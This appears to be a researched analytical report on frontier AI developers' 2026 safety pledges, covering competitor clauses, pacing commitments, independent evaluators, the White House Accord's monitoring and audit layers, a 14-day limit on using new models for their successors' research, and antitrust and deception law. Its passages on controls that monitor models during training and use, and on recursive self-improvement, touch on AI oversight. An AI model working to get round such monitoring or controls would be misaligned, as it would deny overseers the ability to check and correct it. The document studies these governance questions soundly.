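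It is hard to say whether these changes break the Seoul commitments. The promise not to develop or deploy an intolerably risky model makes no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful. But the same text says that the companies' approaches to every numbered paragraph, including the one with that promise, "may evolve". The only condition is that the companies publicly explain the changes and their reasons.

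Anthropic and OpenAI announced their revised safety policies, so they can argue that they kept their commitment. Unannounced weakenings are harder to defend. Zhu found that developers often leave weakenings out of their own accounts of a revision. If announcing a change is enough to keep the commitment, these omissions may be clearer breaches than the changes that were announced.

### Is it better to be careful alone?

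The argument for both changes is that a careful developer that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. Suppose two developers are equally likely to be first to build a very powerful system. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if the careful one is first and 30% if the careless one is, so the overall risk is 20%. If a pause halves the careful developer's risk to 5% but reduces its chance of being first to 20%, the overall risk rises to 25%.

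The result depends on how much worse the rival is. If the rival's risk were 12% instead of 30%, the pause would lower the overall risk only slightly, from 11% to 10.6%. A developer that uses this argument is claiming to be much safer than its competitors, which it is poorly placed to judge fairly. The claim also becomes less true each time the developer relaxes its own safeguards to keep up.

In Gan's model of an AI race, one lab's restraint reduced the danger. But the labs in the model are equally careful, so it makes no difference to safety which of them wins. The result may not hold when some labs are more careful than others.

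Critics worry more about several developers all reserving the right to weaken their safeguards when a rival's are weaker. One of the institute's reviewers described the common position as "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". Suppose two developers have safeguards that rate 9 out of 10, and each may go down to just above the level of its least careful rival. A third developer, which has promised nothing, releases a similar model with safeguards that rate 4. The first two may now go down to 5, though each would have stayed at 9 if the other had been its only rival.

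OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase is supposed to limit this, but it would work less well if several companies used it. Suppose the third developer's release creates a 5% chance of disaster, and four other developers would each add half a percentage point by relaxing their safeguards. Each could argue that its half point is not a meaningful increase, but together they would raise the risk from 5% to 7%.

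Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the reviewers, goes further. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, he says companies once promised to release new systems only with adequate safety measures and now plan to release them "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That is a harsh reading of OpenAI's text, which still calls for development to halt at its highest danger level until safeguards are in place. His statement more fairly describes what could happen if companies often used competitor clauses.

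The objection to one developer restraining itself alone is still serious, and critics who want the old pledges back need to answer it. One possibility is to keep the exit, but with a fixed expiry date and an outside judge who decides when a developer may use it. A developer facing a truly reckless competitor could still respond, but it could no longer release itself from its pledge without outside approval.

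### Did competition cause the changes?

OpenAI's text mentions competition but doesn't show that competition forced the change, because the clause is about what a rival might do later. It suggests that in April 2025 OpenAI expected to face a less careful competitor and wanted to be free to respond, not that it had already lost customers to one.

Competition was more directly part of Anthropic's decision, since the new condition is about its lead and the reported aim was to avoid slowing down. But this explanation comes mainly from the company, and a company that no longer wanted to keep a promise would also rather blame its rivals than admit it. Without records of what Anthropic's leaders discussed, outsiders can't easily tell whether competition was the real reason.

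The timing suggests another explanation. The Future of Life Institute describes the first half of 2026 as a period when models reached abilities that companies themselves judged too dangerous to release without tight restrictions. A promise to pause requires no sacrifice while the dangerous model is years away. By February 2026 the old pledge may have been close to applying, and Anthropic might have reconsidered it for that reason even if its rivals were no stronger than before. But a large part of the sacrifice in pausing is falling behind rivals, so the two explanations overlap.

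The law may also have contributed. The institute notes that companies were updating their frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Once a regulator can ask for a company's safety framework, a cautious lawyer will want the company to promise less in it, for the same reason that some Canadian chemical companies refused to sign their industry's principles.

It is also unclear whether one company's retreat led to the next. One reviewer thinks Anthropic's change "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but OpenAI had added its clause ten months before Anthropic's version 3.0, so Anthropic didn't start the trend with that version. Meta and Google DeepMind both updated their frameworks in April 2026, within two months of Anthropic's change. They could have been imitating Anthropic, but the timing is equally consistent with all four companies responding separately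 to the same pressures.

Later behaviour could help separate these explanations. If fear of rivals is the real reason, a developer should be willing to restore its pledge once the others accept the same one and let outsiders verify that they are keeping it. Several developers have since said that they would slow down if others did too. OpenAI's clause allows a more specific test because the company must announce when it uses the clause. Outsiders could then check whether the rival it blames had released a dangerous system with weaker safeguards, and whether OpenAI lowered its own safeguards before or after that release.

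## What do the 2026 pledges on pace and audits commit AI companies to?

The developers that had loosened their promises to pause soon made new ones. Between July and December 2026, they or their employees called for slower progress, invited outside evaluators into their offices and agreed to hire auditors. The firm promises are mostly about who may check a company's work, with very few about how fast it works.

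### A request for brakes

In July, employees of the leading developers published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,171 signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

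The pledge doesn't commit signatories to slow anything down, so none of them can break it. A chief scientist who signed in July could start a record-breaking training run in August without contradicting it.

The statement could still help companies that would slow down if they trusted each other to do the same. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI developer Thinking Machines, signed partly because he thought it would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. In an assurance game, such knowledge can be enough to change what the players do. But the signers gave up very little by signing, so the statement is better evidence of what many employees want than of what their companies will do.

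### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, describes the essay's three-step plan. Every leading developer would let in independent evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards that limit unchecked progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

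Anthropic committed only to the first step. In a post quoted in The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026), Amodei promised evaluators "permanent, employee-level access to our systems". The evaluators would check whether Anthropic followed its safety measures, report on incidents, and assess during training whether models behaved as intended. Nolan adds that they could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control.

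Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day that "we will do the same", according to Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace*. He gave no timetable beyond saying that OpenAI would have more to share soon. Anthropic would break its promise if it denied the evaluators access or blocked their findings. OpenAI's promise is harder to break because it sets no deadline.

Anthropic started within five weeks. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving access to a team from METR and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and much the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, but the company may redact some material, such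 as customer data and certain details of how its models are built.

In a separate project that began earlier in the year, METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the company's faster progress would help others speed up too.

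His argument is reasonable, but it could apply to much of what evaluators learn about pace. Rivals in Fudenberg and Koh's model need to know how far a firm has got but not how it got there, and METR was able to publish a finding of that kind, that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Rivals have to take METR's word for this because they can't see most of the evidence.

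In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low. But it also published a view the company might have preferred to leave out, that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

If Anthropic locked the evaluators out, METR would know at once and could say so publicly, but Anthropic would owe no fine. It might instead find it harder to recruit. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He claims those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that some candidates may cite a practice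 only to fit in at Anthropic. He also thinks the developers are already giving evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, to protect their intellectual property.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out its four layers of controls and audits:

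- controls that monitor models during training and use, for example to stop them hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor that also assesses them
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the team and the auditor

As Gan noted, none of this limits speed. A company could train its next model ten times as fast as its last one and still comply if its monitoring worked throughout. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, Trump called the standards "morally binding", but the accord sets no penalty. A company that ignored it would risk bad publicity and the administration's displeasure.

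The six companies met the government's AI task force on 3 December and agreed on dates. The table uses the White House's wording as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The last column is an inference from that wording.

| Step | Date | How firm the promise is | What outsiders would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Form an internal team and hire an external auditor** | 31 December 2026 | "Agreed" | The auditor's name, if the company gives it |
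| **Announce a process for putting controls in place** | 31 December 2026 | "Agreed" | The announcement |
| **Have minimum internal standards in place** | 31 January 2027 | "Committed" | Nothing, unless the company publishes them |
| **Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance** | 31 January 2027 | "Will aim" | Nothing, unless the company reports it |

Dates make a promise easier to check, and the Seoul deadline seems to have prompted several companies to act, so the signatories will probably hire their auditors roughly on time. What those auditors examine and who reads their reports matter more. The American chemical industry's experience with certification suggests that auditors who check only procedures may change little.

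Under the accord, the auditor reports its findings to the company's own board, so rivals and customers may never learn of a failure. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House AI task force, has suggested that officials could verify compliance themselves and take enforcement action. "We're not just going to sit around", he said in October, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The task force was then still considering how the government could do this. Kupor also opposed a broad slowdown, because other countries would continue to advance.

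### Six weeks and fourteen days

In late November Anthropic reported a more direct kind of restraint, a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model. Pretraining, the long first stage of training, had been moved from November to January. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how closely the model follows its developers' intentions. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others.

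Amodei wrote that no safety incident prompted the delay, according to Freedom Bunker's hostile article *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

Outsiders can't easily check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, another hostile commentary, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to start. But Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before its shares began trading. A false statement there could have led to a lawsuit, so the prospectus is better evidence of a real delay than the essay.

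Even a real delay of six weeks is small compared with the acceleration that METR found. Suppose Anthropic works twice as fast as it did a year ago. If it stopped everything for six weeks, which it did not, it would still do 92 weeks of work at the old speed in the remaining 46 weeks of the year, or 77% more than in the year before.

Anthropic's other measure targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models. When Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for capability research on its successors for 14 days. It may still use the model for safety and security research. Amodei calls the rule an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that the waiting period could get longer.

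Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days almost laughably short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more model generations would come between the start of runaway self-improvement and dangerously capable AI. The 14-day rule would then delay dangerously capable AI by at most 84 days.

The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one, a 14-day wait delays research by 14(1 − 1/*s*) days. That is seven days if the new model doubles the speed of research, and a little more than two if it raises the speed by a fifth. The rule slows a company most when a new model is a large improvement, which is also when researchers most need time to study it. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every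 leading developer, which would delay research by 30 to 45 days per generation if each model doubled its speed.

Breaches of the 14-day rule could be hard to identify. If an engineer uses the new model to fix a bug in software that both safety and capability researchers need, Anthropic has to decide whether that counts as safety work. METR's evaluators might notice an obvious breach, but a rival couldn't. Anthropic has not named a penalty for breaking the rule.

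There is little evidence that competitors slowed down too. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. It may have trained them earlier, so the releases don't show the pace of its research, but it clearly hadn't stopped selling new capabilities. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI postponed its stock market listing, saying it would continue its safety work first. The delay is a financial sacrifice, but it doesn't limit the company's training.

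Anthropic's six-week delay, unlike its revised promise to pause, did not depend on what its rivals did. But Amodei thinks there is a limit to how far American companies should slow down. In his September essay he wrote that if they gave up more than their lead over Chinese developers, Chinese projects would pull ahead. In November he wrote that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. About four six-week delays would use up a six-month lead. Chinese developers have signed none of these pledges, but if they catch up, American companies could find the pledges harder to keep.

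Companies usually adopt a voluntary code to prevent a law, but Amodei is asking for a law. It would reduce the risk a company takes when it is careful and its rivals are not. Critics suspect another motive, since rules that only large companies can afford would protect those companies from newcomers. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said a refusal would show that they were trying to capture the regulators. Anthropic's delay is a partial answer to him, though a company could accept a short delay and still hope to benefit from the law.

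### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

On 18 September four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers accuse the companies of agreeing to slow down, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent everyone in the country who pays for these services. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

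American competition law forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade, so the subscribers must first prove that there was an agreement. Much of their case relies on the events of 12 September, when the heads of three rival companies publicly endorsed Amodei's essay within nine hours. But *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote only that "Dario is right", and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the details needed working through. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public.

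The executives haven't settled what slowing down means, so they probably haven't agreed to do it. But rivals can form an illegal agreement without signing anything, and private messages might reveal more than these posts do. The subscribers also cite *Pacing the Frontier*, but that is a request to the government. The Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors may generally lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict competition.

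If a court did find an agreement, good intentions might not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The engineers argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, and the court replied that only Congress could decide that competition was too dangerous. Developers who defended a slowdown on the grounds that competition makes AI unsafe would be making a very similar argument.

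Courts are more tolerant of rivals that set common safety standards, which can help customers compare products. An agreement that every new model must pass the same tests looks like such a standard, but an agreement not to start training a larger model before March looks more like a production quota.

Amodei and Altman disagree about whether they need the government's permission. Amodei asked it to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Altman said OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption before starting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman is probably right about evaluators, since each company can admit them without consulting anyone. Amodei has more reason to worry about antitrust law, because his plan includes joint limits on the rate of progress.

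A waiver from the administration might not be enough either, because it wouldn't stop customers from suing, and a customer who wins an antitrust case can recover three times the loss. The Sugar Institute consulted the Justice Department in advance and was still found to have broken antitrust law. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns that the White House Accord may raise similar concerns, because its signatories promise to meet regularly to establish standards. Only Congress could grant a secure exemption.

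The law therefore discourages the conditional promises that game theory recommends, because "I will slow down if you do" sounds like an offer to make an agreement. An unconditional promise is safer in court but gives rivals less reason to comply.

### Could a broken promise count as deception?

Federal law also bans deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The FTC has enforced this ban against companies that broke privacy promises. Facebook accepted an order over such charges in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of violating that order.

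The commission could bring a similar case against an AI developer. Suppose Anthropic told the public that it was keeping to its 14-day rule while its researchers used a new model for capability research on the fifth day. The claim would be specific and false, and investigators could check it against the company's computer records. The commission would also have to show that customers cared. Amodei's essay might help, because he writes that responsible practices sometimes influence customers as well as recruits.

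But many of the 2026 promises are worded too weakly to support such a case. A company that "will aim" to hold a board meeting has not clearly deceived anyone if the meeting is late, and a company can end an experiment by announcing that it is over. Subscribers may also struggle to show they lost anything, since a developer that broke a promise to go slower might give them a better product sooner. The threat of legal action could also lead companies to choose weaker wording.

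The penalty might also be slow. The commission often obtains an order for a first deception, and large fines become possible if the company breaks that order. Andrew Ferguson, the commission's chairman, also helps lead the government's AI task force, so he would be well placed to notice a missed deadline. But suing a signatory would embarrass an administration that prefers companies to police themselves.

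Shareholders could also pressure Anthropic now that it is a listed company. They can sue over false statements that cost them money. A secret breach might raise the share price at first by bringing a profitable model to market earlier, so shareholders would be more likely to sue after somebody exposed the breach or the model caused an accident.

The accord could also matter in court after an accident, even for companies that never signed it. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct over time. A victim's lawyer could ask why a developer had no outside auditor when six of its competitors had promised to hire one. A developer that did have an auditor could use the same argument in its defence, even if the audit had been superficial, much as chemical companies could point to their industry's code.
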